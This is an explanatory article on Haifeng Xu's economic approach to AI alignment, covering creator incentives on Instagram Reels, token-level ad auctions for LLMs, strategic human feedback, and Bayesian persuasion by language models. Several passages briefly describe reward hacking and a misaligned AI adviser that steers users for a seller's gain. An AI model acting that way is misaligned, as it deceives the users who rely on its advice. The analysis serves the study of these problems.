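# Haifeng Xu on AI alignment as a problem of incentives and mechanism design

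## Xu's aims and the economic ideas behind them, 2022 to 2025

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act according to the interests or intentions of the people it serves or affects. In much of the work on it, researchers collect human judgements, train the model until its outputs score well, and test for cases where it still misbehaves. Economists have long studied the similar problem of how an employer or a website can set rules under which the people it depends on, who have their own goals and knowledge, do what it needs. Haifeng Xu, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, applies the economists' tools to machine learning.

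Xu founded the SIGMA lab (Strategic IntelliGence for Machine Agents) at Chicago in 2022 and is now an associate professor there. An early profile, UChicago CS's *New CS and DSI Faculty Haifeng Xu Brings Strategic Intelligence to NeurIPS* (2022), describes the aim as algorithms that "strategically work with humans" and covers papers on topics including advertisers' bidding and the value of training data. In 2023 Xu became an Early Career Fellow of AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme whose fellows imagine that AI has turned out well by 2050 and ask what made the difference. When UChicago CS reported the award, the first topic it listed for Xu was machine learning in settings where the parties do not cooperate, "under information asymmetry, incentive conflicts, and deception". Xu's AI2050 project concerns online content, where generative AI could bring "uneven human-AI competition and distorted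 creator incentives", according to Schmidt Sciences' *Haifeng Xu*.

From 2024 the talks turn to large language models (LLMs), which produce text by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution. In October 2024 TrAC (2024), an AI centre at Iowa State University, hosted Xu's "Economic Designs of Large Language Models". According to the abstract, LLMs in commerce need designs that account for users' preferences, social welfare and attempts at manipulation. One of its two examples is text that must serve several parties with different tastes, as in an advertising auction. In his September 2025 talk, *Towards Agentic Intelligence* (UChicago CS, 2025), Xu looked back on work that coordinates rational agents, human or machine, "towards better welfare". The December 2025 seminar in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* (2025)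 covered mechanism design, forecasting and information design, which means choosing what a decision maker learns in order to influence the decision.

The word "alignment" does not appear in these abstracts, the project description or Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a long 2025 interview. The fellowship article uses the phrase "aligned with human values", but to describe projects across the whole group of fellows. A closer case is a paper Xu co-authored, *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, in which Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) offer their model as an audit tool that helps platforms "align their immediate objectives with sustainable, long-term goals".

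Xu describes the aim as welfare, the total benefit to the people a system affects. In the interview, Xu warned that a designer who ignores how people will react "might improve accuracy at the expense of people's overall welfare". The dblp bibliography lists a 2025 paper by Nir Rosenfeld and Xu whose title states the thesis, "Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy". An alignment researcher could agree with this, but readers have to infer the link to alignment.

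### Hidden knowledge and hidden effort

Economists call the party that wants something done the principal and the party that does it the agent. An agent in this sense need not be software; a plumber is one. The difficulty comes from what the principal cannot see.

Sometimes the agent has private information. For example, a buyer knows what a painting is worth to them, but the seller does not. If the seller asks for bids and charges the highest bidder their own bid, every buyer has a reason to bid less than the painting is worth to them. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, a buyer who bids low risks losing the painting and cannot lower the price they would pay, so each buyer does best by bidding honestly. Rules are incentive compatible when honest or desired behaviour is also each party's best choice. Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested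 parties produce a desired outcome.

In other cases, the agent's effort is hidden. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) distinguish mechanism design, which gets people to report truthfully, from contract design, which gets them to work in earnest. A contract fixes in advance what the principal pays for each observable result. Contracts are necessary because the principal sees results but not the agent's effort, a problem called moral hazard.

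A small example shows what moral hazard costs. An agent can do a job carefully or carelessly. Careful work costs the agent 1 and succeeds with probability 0.9; careless work costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.5. A flat wage gets careless work, since the agent collects it either way and saves the 1. So the principal pays some amount t for success and nothing for failure. Care then earns the agent 0.9t − 1 on average and carelessness earns 0.5t, and the agent takes care if

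0.9t − 1 ≥ 0.5t, that is, if t ≥ 2.5.

At t = 2.5, the principal pays 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 on average for work that costs the agent 1. The agent keeps the other 1.25, the same amount it would earn on average by being careless under this contract (0.5 × 2.5). The principal could avoid this premium by fining the agent for failure, but the standard model rules out negative payments.

The premium can also lead the principal to prefer careless work. Suppose success is worth 4 to the principal. Care raises the expected value of the job from 2 to 3.6 and costs 1, so the two parties together are better off with it. But the principal keeps 3.6 − 2.25 = 1.35 by paying for care, and keeps 2 by paying nothing and accepting careless work. Even a principal who understands the situation perfectly will prefer to pay for care only if success is worth more than 5.625.

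The payment needed to get careful work depends on how well the result reveals care. If careless work succeeded with probability 0.8, the payment for success would have to be 10, and the average payment would be 9. If careful and careless work produced the same results equally often, no payment would be enough. Dütting and colleagues, crediting Hermalin and Katz, give the general rule that a principal cannot induce an action if some mixture of other actions costs the agent less and leads to the same results with the same probabilities. Benchmark hacking, the term Xu and co-authors use for tuning a model to an evaluation without improving its general ability, is a problem of this kind.

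Contract theorists use "misaligned preferences" in a narrow sense, to mean that the principal enjoys the reward while the agent bears the cost. Dütting and colleagues extend the idea to AI agents (software that acts), which providers now mostly charge for by the token or by subscription. In their survey, they suggest paying a marketing agent according to profit or audience engagement, so that its incentives match the brand's. The theory assumes that the agent has costs and responds to payment, which is safe to assume of the company selling the software but much less obviously true of the model inside it.

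### What a platform's rule does to its creators

Before language models, Xu's main example of incentives at work was the recommendation platform. YouTube or Instagram decides which videos reach which users, and because creators depend on the resulting attention, the matching rule also influences what they make next. In the interview, Xu complained that many platforms heavily favour "hot" topics such as pop music and sports and neglect people who like history or classical music. In the *Unveiling* paper, Yao and colleagues find that recommending purely by relevance, with little exploration, raises users' satisfaction in the short term but reduces the richness of the content over time.

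*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which Xu wrote with co-authors at Meta and elsewhere, illustrates the mechanism with a toy case. Five users sit on a map of tastes, one in the centre and four around it at equal distances. Five creators each choose a point on the map, and a user enjoys a video more the closer it lies. The best arrangement is one creator per user, and it is also an equilibrium, since no creator would gain by moving away from it. But the creators start elsewhere and try one small step at a time, keeping a step only if it benefits them. In the simulation, two of them end up sharing the central user, two serve one outer user each, and the last stays between the remaining two users and satisfies neither. Creators get stuck at the centre because it is near everyone. A creator who leaves it loses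 attention at once and gains from a neglected user only after a longer move.

When the platform halves the credit that creators earn from the central user, two creators leave the centre and move towards the neglected users, though their character hasn't changed. Yao and colleagues say that platforms should not blame creators for being selfish or short-sighted, since the platform is the one that knows what users want. Here the designer of the rules has the private information, which is the reverse of the painting sale.

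Their general method repeats this correction automatically. The platform sorts users into groups, gives each group a weight, and regularly multiplies the weight by exp(−α × the group's average satisfaction), where α sets the speed of adjustment. After rescaling, the weights of satisfied groups fall and those of badly served groups rise. Yao and colleagues prove that such a step raises total welfare when there are very many creators and the users divide evenly into groups with unrelated tastes. For real audiences, the method is a heuristic. The platform can apply the weights to payments, so that creators earn more for a view from a neglected user, or to visibility, so that more creators can reach that user. In simulations with artificial users and with film ratings, both versions did better than making no adjustment. Weighting payments slightly reduced large groups' satisfaction while helping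 small groups, and one of the visibility versions helped every group in the artificial data.

### The test on Instagram Reels

They tested the visibility version live on a platform that the published paper names as Instagram Reels. The platform's existing system showed a user only those brand-new videos that scored in the top 1 percent for predicted relevance. The test loosened this threshold for groups with high weights and updated the weights daily. It ran for three weeks with two arms, each containing 3 percent of the platform's creators and 3 percent of its users. Users saw only videos by creators in their own arm, so a creator who responded to the new rule would affect only users in the arm where it applied.

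| Measure | Change against the control arm |
| --- | --- |
| Likes per impression | +1.13% |
| Impressions of new videos | +0.76% |
| Impressions of videos less than two hours old | +3.7% |
| Topics watched per user | +0.71% |
| Daily active creators, over 1,000 followers | +0.17% |
| Daily active creators, all others | +0.06% |

Yao and colleagues report that the gains for users were statistically significant. The percentages are modest, but on a platform of this size they involve many people. The study used likes per impression as a proxy for user welfare. This measure is convenient because creators can also see likes, but it leaves out whatever users value without liking it on the platform.

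The evidence is thinner for creators, who are the reason for the work. Yao and colleagues think the results suggest that many creators made more targeted videos for niche groups, but the results include no direct measure of what creators made. Better distribution of videos that people would have uploaded anyway could account for much of the rise in likes. Activity among popular creators rose from week to week (−0.2, +0.24 and +0.48 percent), and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that three weeks may have been too short for most creators to respond. Before the test, the team had found a correlation of 0.2 between how much of a topic the platform delivered and how much of it creators produced. This fits the theory, but the causation could run in either direction.

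In the abstract for a March 2025 talk, *Rethinking Online Content Ecosystems through the Lens of Computational Economics* (UChicago CS, 2025), Xu describes this line of work as designing "creator reward mechanisms" and mentions live tests with about 10 million users on Reels. The reward in the published test was a larger potential audience. Paying creators more for serving neglected users, which is how most people would read the phrase, worked only in simulation.

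### Human creators against generative AI

The AI2050 project studies what happens when one competitor is a machine that learned from the others. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024), with Xu as senior author, adapts the Tullock contest, a standard economic model in which each player's share of the prize equals their share of the total effort. Here the prize is an audience. The AI's output depends entirely on human work. If human creators together produce an amount s on some topic, the AI produces α·s^b, where α measures how efficiently it uses data and the exponent b, between 0 and 1, measures how fast it improves with more data. In the model, the AI costs nothing to run and does not plan.

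With the AI as one extra competitor, the contest has exactly one stable outcome, provided that the AI's output grows with human content at least as fast as the audience does. For large markets, Yao, Li and colleagues also prove lower and upper bounds on total human output, neither of which includes b, the AI's rate of improvement. They see this as an encouraging sign of "symbiosis". But the lower bound is the upper bound divided by 2α + 2 (both apply to a fixed power of output), so it falls as models use data more efficiently. In the simulations, human output and human payoffs both shrink as the AI gets stronger. They add that some individual creators may do much worse even where total output holds up.

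A second version lets every creator switch to AI at no cost. With several topics, there may be no stable outcome. Yao, Li and colleagues construct an example in which two creators' choices cycle: the first adopts AI, the second responds by working less, the AI gets worse for lack of fresh material, the first returns to working by hand, and the second then adopts AI. With a single topic and a further condition on the growth rates, a stable outcome exists in which the least efficient creators switch. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, nearly all of them switch. In the simulations, the average payoff of creators still working by hand rises as the AI improves, sometimes above that of the AI users, but this average excludes everyone who has already switched.

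None of this is based on data about real creators. In the interview, Xu summed up the lab's first, "relatively simple" model by saying that AI would supplement human creation and "never override it". In the contest model, at least, that reassurance is partly built in, because the AI is assumed to draw all its strength from human work and so cannot outlast it. The theorems don't cover an AI that keeps improving without human work. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (Esmaeili, Bhawalkar, Feng and colleagues, 2024), another paper from the project, treats humanity as one player and generative AI as the other.

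Xu sounded less sure when talking about the real market. If rewards are badly designed, Xu said, more and more people may leave, and then "who is going to provide the data for us to train those models?" Xu hopes that good human work will grow more valuable as training material and that creators will band together to bargain over it. Xu's examples are Google's payments to Reddit and OpenAI's licences with news companies. In the contest model, by contrast, creators earn only from the audience they attract, and the AI learns from their work for free.

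## Auctions that let several parties shape a model's text, 2023 to 2024

Each creator in Xu's platform models makes their own content, but with a language model several parties can share one text, the kind of case Xu discussed in the October 2024 talk. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) presents an auction for this case. Xu, one of the paper's five authors, did the work as visiting faculty at Google Research, where the other four were based. In the opening example, an airline and a resort both want to advertise trips to Hawaii. The whole space could go to the higher bidder, but an LLM can easily write a sentence that promotes both. The auction decides how much influence each advertiser has on that sentence and what each pays.

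### Bidding for the next token

The auction works one token at a time. Each advertiser supplies a model and a single number as its bid. For each token, the auctioneer collects the models' probability distributions, mixes them according to the bids, draws a token from the mixture and charges the advertisers. All the models then continue from the same text.

Auction theory usually gives each bidder a value for every outcome. Here the auctioneer knows only the distribution that each advertiser's model produces, which Dütting and colleagues treat as the advertiser's ideal. They assume very little about how the advertiser ranks other distributions. Under these "robust preferences", an advertiser prefers one mixture to another only if, for every token, the first mixture's probability is at least as close to the ideal as the second's and on the same side of it. Suppose there are two possible tokens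 and the ideal is (0.6, 0.4). The advertiser prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), because both give the first token too much weight and (0.7, 0.3) is closer to the ideal. But (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) cannot be ranked, because (0.5, 0.5) is closer to the ideal while (0.8, 0.2) gives more weight to the token that the advertiser likes more.

The authors then require an auction to have two properties. Payment monotonicity means that, with the other bids fixed, an advertiser pays at least as much for one bid as for another if and only if the first brings it a mixture at least as good. Consistent aggregation means that if one bid brings a strictly better mixture than another against some set of rival bids, it brings one at least as good against every other set.

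They prove that any auction with both properties is equivalent, after relabelling the bids, to one with monotone aggregation, where a higher bid always gives the advertiser a mixture at least as good as a lower bid would. This condition is strict because robust preferences leave many pairs of mixtures unranked, yet the advertiser must be able to rank any two it could get by changing its own bid.

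### Two ways of mixing

The simplest rule is a weighted average. If advertiser i bids bᵢ and its model gives token t the probability pᵢ(t), linear mixing gives the token the probability

q(t) = Σ bᵢ pᵢ(t) / Σ bᵢ.

A higher bid moves this mixture straight towards the bidder's ideal, so the rule is monotone. Log-linear mixing instead averages the logarithms of the probabilities, with the same weights, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

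Both rules come from thought experiments about training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a dataset. If each advertiser's model had learned from a different dataset, a model trained on all the data, weighted by the bids, would produce the linear mixture. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward, which is learned from human judgements, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started from. If the advertisers' models had all started from the same model and differed only in their rewards, training on the bid-weighted average reward would produce the log-linear mixture.

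Log-linear mixing is not monotone. Suppose two advertisers' ideal probabilities for three tokens are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). They agree about the first token, but with equal bids the rule gives it a probability of 5/9, more than either wants. An advertiser who raises its bid from zero therefore moves this token's probability away from its own ideal before bringing it back. So the guarantees fail for the rule that most resembles how developers align models. Dütting and colleagues still consider the rule reasonable for advertisers whose preferences match the distance measure used in RLHF.

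The rules also differ when the advertisers' models disagree. Linear mixing is equivalent to picking one advertiser at random, with probability proportional to its bid, and sampling the token from its model. Under log-linear mixing, a token stays unlikely if any substantial bidder's model makes it almost impossible, so the rule favours tokens to which all the models give a reasonable probability.

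### What a bidder pays

In a second-price auction for a painting, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. A mixture has no single winner, so the paper applies the idea to the random draw that selects the token. It shows that for any monotone rule, the auctioneer can arrange the draw so that, once the random number is fixed, raising a bid changes the token at most once, and in the bidder's favour. The bidder pays the bid at which the change happens. If a bid of zero would have produced the same token, the bidder pays nothing.

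Take linear mixing with two tokens, where bidder 1's ideal is (0.8, 0.2) and bidder 2's is (0.2, 0.8). If both bid 1, the mixture is (0.5, 0.5). More generally, when bidder 1 bids x against a rival bid of 1, the first token has probability 0.8 − 0.6/(1 + x). The auctioneer draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes the first token if the number is below this probability. If the draw is 0.1, the first token appears even without a bid from bidder 1, who pays nothing. If it is 0.4, the first token appears only because of the bid, and any bid above 0.5 would have been enough, so bidder 1 pays 0.5. If it is 0.7, the second token appears and bidder 1 again pays nothing. On average, bidder 1 pays

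∫₀¹ [0.5 − (0.8 − 0.6/(1 + x))] dx = 0.6 ln 2 − 0.3 ≈ 0.116 per token.

The general formula for the expected payment is

zᵢ(bᵢ) = ½ ∫₀^bᵢ [‖q(x) − pᵢ‖₁ − ‖q(bᵢ) − pᵢ‖₁] dx,

where q(x) is the mixture if the advertiser bids x, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all tokens. Influence gets expensive quickly. If bidder 1 bids 3 instead of 1, the first token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.65, but the expected payment more than triples, to about 0.38.

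UChicago CS described the method as incentive compatible. This is true of the bids if an advertiser gains a fixed amount for each unit the mixture moves towards the advertiser's ideal. The formula then has the standard form for a truthful auction, so the advertiser does best by bidding that amount. For other advertisers, the paper proves only the weaker properties above.

### The demonstration on Bard

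The authors tried both rules on a version of Google's Bard that they had modified to reveal its token probabilities. Each "advertiser" was the same model with a different prompt, such as a request for a one-sentence advertisement for a flight with Alpha Airlines or a stay at the Beta Resort. In another test, the resort competed with a rival, the Gamma Hotel. The table lists the brands named in the sample texts. The bid share is Alpha's in the first pair of columns and Gamma's in the second.

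| Bid share | Alpha and Beta, linear | Alpha and Beta, log-linear | Gamma and Beta, linear | Gamma and Beta, log-linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Alpha | Alpha | Gamma Hotel | Gamma Hotel |
| 0.75 | both | Alpha | Gamma Hotel | Gamma Hotel |
| 0.6 and 0.55 | both | Alpha | Gamma Hotel | Gamma Hotel |
| 0.5 | both | both | "Gamma Resort" | Gamma Hotel |
| 0.45 | both | both | "Beta Hotel" | Beta Resort |
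| 0.4 | both | Beta | Gamma Hotel | Beta Resort |
| 0.25 and 0 | Beta | Beta | Beta Resort | Beta Resort |

Linear mixing produced joint advertisements over a much wider range of bids. With the two rivals, it also produced a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which exists. This can easily happen when a lottery picks each token, since one model may supply the first half of a name and the other the second. Dütting and colleagues expect further training to fix the mixed-up names. The change from one brand to the other was not smooth, since the text from linear mixing went back to naming the Gamma Hotel at a share of 0.4. Some texts also included offers that were not in the prompts, such as a week at the resort for $1000.

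The paper won the best paper award at the 2024 Web Conference, chosen from 2,008 submissions. According to UChicago CS, Xu reported that the method "performs very well" on Bard and thought the paper probably won because it combined theory with implementation. The published demonstration consists of sample texts, one for each rule and bid share. It shows that mixing can produce readable advertisements, but it doesn't measure their value to advertisers or readers.

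### Misreported models

The payment rule charges bidders according to their bids, but the auctioneer assumes that the models they submit are honest. Suppose bidder 1 in the example submits a model with the distribution (1, 0) instead of its true ideal, (0.8, 0.2). With both bids at 1, the mixture becomes (0.6, 0.4), and by the same formula bidder 1 pays 0.8 ln 2 − 0.4, or about 0.155. This is 40 percent less than the roughly 0.259 that bidder 1 would pay to get the same mixture with an honest model, which would require a bid of 2.

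The authors thought it implausible that an advertiser could manipulate token probabilities well enough to get a better text overall. Predicting the effect on a whole text is harder than in a two-token example, but an advertiser needs little foresight to exaggerate its enthusiasm for its own brand in the model it submits.

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) raised this objection in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*. They also objected that an advertiser's spending grows with the length of the text, and that an advertiser may pay for most of a sentence about cheap flights and then lose the token that would have been its name.

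Their own auction, MOSAIC, compares whole replies. It generates a set of candidates, collects each advertiser's reported value for each one, and picks a reply at random with probabilities that depend on these values. Under the payment rule, each advertiser does best on average over the random draw by reporting honestly, whatever the others report and however few candidates there are. An advertiser may still lose money on a particular reply, though in the experiments advertisers gained on average.

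### Whether the models plan ahead

Dütting and colleagues acknowledged that advertisers care about the finished text, not single words. They defended the token-by-token design partly by arguing that existing LLMs do not "plan ahead". Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, have since found planning in some models.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found internal activity representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), the change shows that the representation affected the output.

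Later studies disagree about how common this is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. By altering a model's internal state at one position near the end of the first line, they changed both the later rhyme and the words leading up to it, and they call such planning universal. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found simple planning in the Qwen-3 family, such as writing "an" because "accountant" was coming next, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably. In couplets, they could change the rhyme, but the words before it did not fit the new rhyme any better. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in three model families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. The other models continued to rely on the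 word they had to rhyme with.

The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues often intervened on the last word of the first line, which would also change the rhyme in a model that only looks back at that word. But they also found that the second line still tended to lead to the right rhyme when the first line was removed, which is harder to explain without planning. So at least some models plan, although in the open models tested the planning is mostly simple and short-range. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with model size.

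The auction's theorems hold whether or not the model plans ahead, because a model that plans still turns the text so far into a distribution over the next token. But planning weakens the case for treating that distribution as the advertiser's ideal, because the model may choose a word to suit the ending it would write, when in the auction a rival may write the ending instead.

### Adding the reader

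In the token auction, only advertisers bid, and the readers of the text have no say. This matters for alignment, because the text affects readers too. Soumalias and colleagues add a reference model, which writes the reply that would be most useful to the user, and penalise the auction for departing from it. Their objective is that of RLHF, with the advertisers' combined value in place of the reward learned from human judgements. The ideal probability of a reply y is proportional to

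π_ref(y) · exp(Σ rᵢ(y) / τ),

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, rᵢ(y) is its value to advertiser i, and τ sets the weight of the reference model. Suppose that two replies are equally likely under the reference model and one is worth 1 more to the advertisers. With τ = 1 it becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with τ = 0.25 about 55 times. The platform chooses τ, so it also decides how much the user's interests count.

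Xu and three of his co-authors on the token auction returned to the idea with Dirk Bergemann and Marek Bojko in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024). They acknowledge that the earlier auction assumed models were reported truthfully. In their new setting, advertisers have private preferences and also private information about what users want, which could improve the reply. They prove that payments based only on the advertisers' reports cannot always produce the best outcome. They therefore set payments after the user has responded, using clicks or follow-up questions to estimate what the user wanted. An advertiser pays for pulling the reply away from the reference model, and may receive money if its information makes the reply better for the others.

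Under this scheme, honesty is an advertiser's best choice if the other advertisers are honest, the estimate is right on average, and the advertisers' rewards depend linearly on the estimate. If the estimate only approaches the truth as data accumulate, the gain from lying shrinks towards zero. The scheme therefore depends heavily on whether clicks reveal what users want. Text that attracts clicks without helping anyone would distort the payments, which is a form of reward hacking, also a problem in RLHF.

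### Honest mistakes and strategic lies in human feedback

Dütting and colleagues compare their auction with RLHF, which also tries to bring a model's output closer to people's preferences. RLHF changes the model itself, while the auction combines the outputs of several models without changing them. The researchers see incentives as the main difference, because RLHF assumes that people give genuine feedback, while an auction has to deal with parties who may misrepresent what they want. This difference is smaller than it sounds, since their auction also assumes that the advertisers' models are genuine.

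Xu studied unreliable feedback more directly in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which Schmidt Sciences lists among the results of the AI2050 project. One stated motivation is aligning machine learning models with human preferences. In the paper's model, a system repeatedly shows a user two options and learns only which one the user picks. The user tends to pick the better option, but in round t can misjudge the difference between the two by as much as C·t^(ρ−1), where C is a constant and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the user improves. The limit on the error falls to a tenth of its initial size by round 100 if ρ = 0.5, and stays constant if ρ = 1.

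They measure the system's regret, its total shortfall compared with always showing the best option. In the worst case, the regret over T rounds is at least proportional to

d · max(√T, T^ρ),

where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe an option. Errors that fade quickly (ρ ≤ 0.5) do not change the rate at which regret grows, but slower improvement is costly. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, while T^0.75 is 1000. The bound holds even if the system knows ρ. Other researchers had found the same rate for feedback that an adversary corrupts at will, so the fact that people improve may not make learning from them any easier. The authors say only that their result "hints" at this, because the earlier settings differ from theirs.

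They also give an algorithm, RoSMID, that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors by learning more slowly when ρ is large. If ρ is unknown, the designer has to guess how cautious to be, and caution slows learning even when the feedback is accurate. The experiments used only simulated users.

The users in this model misperceive their own preferences but do not mean to deceive. A labeller with a lasting reason to lie would correspond to ρ = 1, where the bound does not rule out the system doing badly forever. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies such labellers and shows that just one can ruin the result of an existing method, for example by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

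They also prove that if a method gives none of its k labellers any reason to lie, it can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which a rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. To limit lying, they estimate each labeller's preferences separately and use the median, which a single exaggerated report can hardly move. Labellers then gain almost nothing by lying once each has supplied enough varied data, but only if the system can adjust each relevant feature of its behaviour independently of the others.

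Payments can also discourage misreporting. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups, such as the hospitals of a city, that share the cost of training one model. Each group reports its size and a reward function. Without payments, a group can usually gain by understating how much it values the replies it likes least. If the provider charges each group for the loss that its report causes the others, honest reporting is the best choice, and remains nearly the best when the reports contain small errors. This addresses the misreporting that the token auction left open, at least for groups that can weigh money against the quality of a model's replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments, which they consider impractical in many real applications.

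## Language models that inform and persuade, 2024 to 2025

When a user asks a language model for advice, the model has the information and the user makes the decision, unlike cases where labellers or hospitals hold information that the system needs. Information design, a topic of Xu's December 2025 seminar, covers this case. Its standard model, Bayesian persuasion, comes from a 2011 paper by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. A sender commits in advance to a rule for revealing facts. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message it produces, updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability given new evidence), and then acts.

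### A recommendation that helps only the seller

Suppose a product suits 30 percent of buyers, and a shopping assistant can tell which ones but the buyers can't. Each buys only if the chance that the product suits them is at least one half. Nobody buys without advice, or if the assistant recommends the product to everyone, because that recommendation carries no information. If the assistant recommends the product only to the buyers it suits, those 30 percent buy it.

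The seller can sell more by having the assistant recommend the product to every buyer it suits and to three sevenths of the rest. Out of 100 buyers, that means the 30 it suits and 30 of the other 70. Each buyer who gets a recommendation then has an even chance of a good fit, which is enough for all 60 to buy. No recommendation rule can produce more sales, because the product must suit at least half of the people who buy it, and it suits only 30.

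Every buyer has reasoned correctly. But if buyers gain 1 from a good purchase and lose 1 from a bad one, the gains and losses cancel out, and they do no better on average than with no advice. Under the rule that leads 30 percent to buy, they would gain 0.3 each on average.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a general version of this problem. A user guesses the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, and a misaligned AI that has the answers tries to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. If the answers are independent, the AI's best rule for giving advice leaves the user no better off than guessing alone. If they are related, the user may gain something, since advice about one answer can reveal information about another. Yachbes and Tardos prove that this gain is at most half the gain from full information.

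The sender's commitment matters because a seller who could secretly change the rule would recommend the product to everyone, and buyers would stop listening. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats the release of a model with fixed weights as such a commitment. But buyers also need to know the rule, and with a commercial assistant they may have to infer it from experience.

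Xu studied this subject well before language models. In 2016, he and Shaddin Dughmi began the study of how hard it is to compute a sender's best rule. Yachbes and Tardos recount that the two later found that with many receivers, the problem is often manageable if the sender can message each one privately, but can be hard even to approximate if everyone sees the same message. A chatbot talks to its users one at a time, which is the easier case for the sender.

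### Slogans that shift beliefs

In the standard model, only the link between messages and facts matters, and wording has no effect. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), which Xu wrote with six co-authors, adds wording to the model by distinguishing framing from signalling. A framing is a message that the sender chooses before learning the facts, such as a slogan for a whole product line. It gives the receiver an initial belief, and this step need not follow Bayes' rule. A signal, such as a discount on particular products, depends on the facts, and the receiver uses it to update the initial belief by Bayes' rule.

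In the buying example, suppose the assistant recommends the product to all the buyers it suits and to half of the rest. A recommendation then means a 46 percent chance of a fit (30 out of 65), which is too low for anyone to buy. Now suppose a slogan raises buyers' initial belief that the product suits them from 30 percent to one third. Buyers then think a recommendation means a 50 percent chance of a fit, so all 65 percent who get one buy. But the product still suits only 30 percent, so 35 of the 65 purchases are bad and buyers are worse off than with no advice. This cannot happen in the standard model, where buyers have accurate initial beliefs and would ignore harmful advice.

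Dütting and colleagues illustrate the jump with a prosecutor whose choice of words raises a judge's initial belief in guilt from 0.33 to one third. The conviction rate goes from 0 to about 0.66. (Their description of the prosecutor's rule swaps "innocent" and "guilty"; the numbers work with the two exchanged.)

They then ask how hard it is for the sender to find the best strategy:

- If the wording is fixed, a standard linear program finds the best signals efficiently.
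- If the signals are fixed, finding the best initial belief to induce is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Even close approximation is hard, and this is so even if words could produce any belief and the sender knew exactly which words produced which. Because of the jumps, a small error in predicting the belief can also ruin the plan.
- If the sender can choose both, the payoff changes smoothly with the belief. In the buying example, an initial belief of q (up to one half) allows sales of 0.3 + 0.7q/(1 − q), which is 60 percent at q = 0.3, 65 percent at one third and 77 percent at 0.4.

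Their algorithm for the joint problem does at least as well as the best exact strategy, provided the receiver will follow recommendations very slightly against their own interest. Its running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. An efficient exact algorithm exists if words can produce any belief and the sender cares only about what the receiver does, but whether one exists in general is an open question.

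In practice, the sender has to guess what a slogan will make people believe, so in the experiment a language model plays the receiver's role. The sender is a fictional outdoor brand, Himalaya, trying to sell to people who care mostly about style. Each of its products is either chic or functional, and either durable or not, which makes four categories. The framing is a slogan and a description of the product range. The signal is an advertisement with a discount, an advertisement without one, or no advertisement.

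To test the stand-in, the researchers took Patagonia's actual text for its outerwear and asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times each, what the target customers would believe about the products. They also recruited 55 people through the study-recruitment site Prolific. For every pair of categories, participants judged which one the target customer would think more likely, and a statistical model turned their answers into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the human average. Claude's were further off but put the categories in the same order, and the brand's predicted payoff was similar under all three sets of beliefs.

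Next, a model repeatedly rewrote the framing, starting from Patagonia's text. GPT-5.2 estimated the resulting belief, a linear program found the best discounts, and another model call scored the text for soundness, to catch invented claims. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude improved on the starting text. Claude made bolder changes and improved on it more. But the score depended on GPT-5.2's estimates, and the human check covered only the original text. Optimizing for a simulated customer may produce slogans that work on the simulation but not on people, which would be another case of reward hacking.

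### House listings written for one buyer

Xu's group has also tested persuasive text on people. *AI Realtor* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), first posted that year as *Grounded Persuasive Language Generation for Automated Marketing*, presents a system that writes descriptions of homes for sale, using data on about 50,000 listings from the property site Zillow. Economic theory guided the system's design, but the researchers do not claim that it solves the formal persuasion problem.

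The system first predicts which selling points, such as "bright room", a home's recorded attributes can support. The predictor was trained on listings by human realtors and matches them 69 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always guessing the more common answer. The system also looks for features that are rare among comparable homes. One text described a flat's ample storage as "a rarity in similarly priced listings", and a participant gave this as a reason for preferring it.

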